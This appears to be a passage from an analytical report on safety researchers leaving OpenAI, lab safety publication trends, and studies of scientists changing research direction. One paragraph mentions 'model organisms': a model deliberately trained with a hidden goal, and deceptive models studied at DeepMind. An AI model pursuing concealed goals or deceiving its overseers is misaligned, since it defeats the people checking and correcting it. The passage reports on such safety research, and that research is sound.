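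In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (The Next Web). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

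Both accounts could be mostly true if the same people now do similar work in separate groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also makes a reasonable case for such a split, pointing out that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models they assess.

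People who stayed at OpenAI are hard to compare with those who left because conditions changed for the people who stayed too. The company closed or broke up its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams in less than two years. A Superalignment researcher who wanted to continue her work in 2024 may have had a better chance of doing so at Anthropic, where several former colleagues continued theirs, than by staying at OpenAI.

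### What the labs publish

These teams can't show whether Geoffrey Irving is right that labs narrow safety research as a whole. A count of publications would be better evidence. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted 80 of them into nine approaches.

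Delaney and colleagues also identified three research gaps that companies had little incentive to fill: safety by design, the safety of many interacting AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Companies had published few or no papers on these subjects, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect the companies' incentives to improve much.

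This gives Irving some support, but it covers only one period. Measuring whether research narrowed would require sorting papers from later years in the same way. Even then, the numbers would be small. Eighty papers across nine approaches average about nine each, so an approach could seem to collapse because one productive researcher had left. Companies also keep some safety research secret, sometimes for good reasons, so a low count of papers doesn't necessarily mean they neglected an approach.

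The forecast about incentives has already proved wrong about model organisms, which are now an ordinary part of research at the labs. Marks and his colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal practised finding it. DeepMind's interpretability team listed model organisms of deception among the subjects it would turn to after SAEs. On this subject, at least, the labs' research has broadened since 2024.

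A newer survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimates how many people work on each approach, including the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability. It doesn't include how many of them work at frontier labs, so it doesn't settle the question either.

### How often scientists change direction

Studies of other sciences can at least show whether it is unusual for a researcher to change direction. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) linked two papers by the same scientist if they shared references, and treated the resulting clusters of papers as topics. Most scientists had only a few topics, but recent scientists switched between theirs more often than earlier generations did.

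Switching in this sense includes going back and forth. A physicist who alternates between two subjects for 30 years switches constantly but never makes a lasting change to her agenda, which is what this report means by a change. By this standard, Irving's years of alternating between large models and proofs were fairly normal.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists move. They used millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's earlier papers cited:

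pivot = 1 − similarity of the two sets of citations

The pivot ranges from 0, if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, if it cites none of the old journals. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new lists of citation counts. For a researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the cosine and the pivot are both 0.5.

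Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the penalty arises because scientists tend to change direction when their work is already going badly. They looked at scientists whom outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed or pulled into new areas, and found a substantial penalty there too. Leaving one's expertise behind therefore probably contributes to the penalty.

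Scientists also seem reluctant to change research topics even when they are paid to. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. It used data on how they responded when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, invited applications on particular topics. Even a small change of direction required substantial funding. The scientists who pursued the targeted grants also seemed to be more productive, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted.

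### What this means for the leavers

If large changes of direction set researchers back, Jacob Hilton's move from language models to theory needs more explanation than Jan Leike's growing interest in how commercial models behave. Hilton's move would count as a large pivot by Hill and colleagues' measure, although he, like Richard Ngo, was returning to a subject he had studied before. The general finding therefore gives some support to the selection explanation, since people with a second area of expertise can change direction with less of a setback and may be more willing to leave.

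Myers's result counts somewhat against the employer explanation. If medical researchers won't change direction much for a grant, it seems unlikely that the Alignment Project could turn many committed experimenters into theorists with a few hundred thousand pounds each. The result is less informative about the resource explanation. A scientist who ignores a targeted grant can usually carry on in her own laboratory, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI loses hers, and that may change her work much more than the offer of a grant would.

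Researchers also lose less by changing direction in AI safety than in a mature field like medicine, where expertise can stay useful for decades. SAEs became popular with interpretability researchers after an Anthropic paper in October 2023, and DeepMind's team was cutting back its work on them 17 months later. When methods go out of date that quickly, never changing direction is risky too.

The field is also small. If three people left a group of 30 working on pragmatic interpretability, the group would lose a tenth of its staff, and all three might have left because of the same argument or the same bad month at one company. A single event like that has little effect on an average over millions of papers, but it can skew the results of a dozen case studies.

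Some of the leavers, including Irving and Jain, also had unusually good access to money. Most scientists have to fit their plans to the grants available, so Myers's estimates are a poor guide to these leavers.

Citation data would also miss much of what the leavers produce, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios and William Saunders's Senate testimony. A study that compares scientists' earlier and later papers would exclude Leopold Aschenbrenner, because he stopped writing papers to run a hedge fund.
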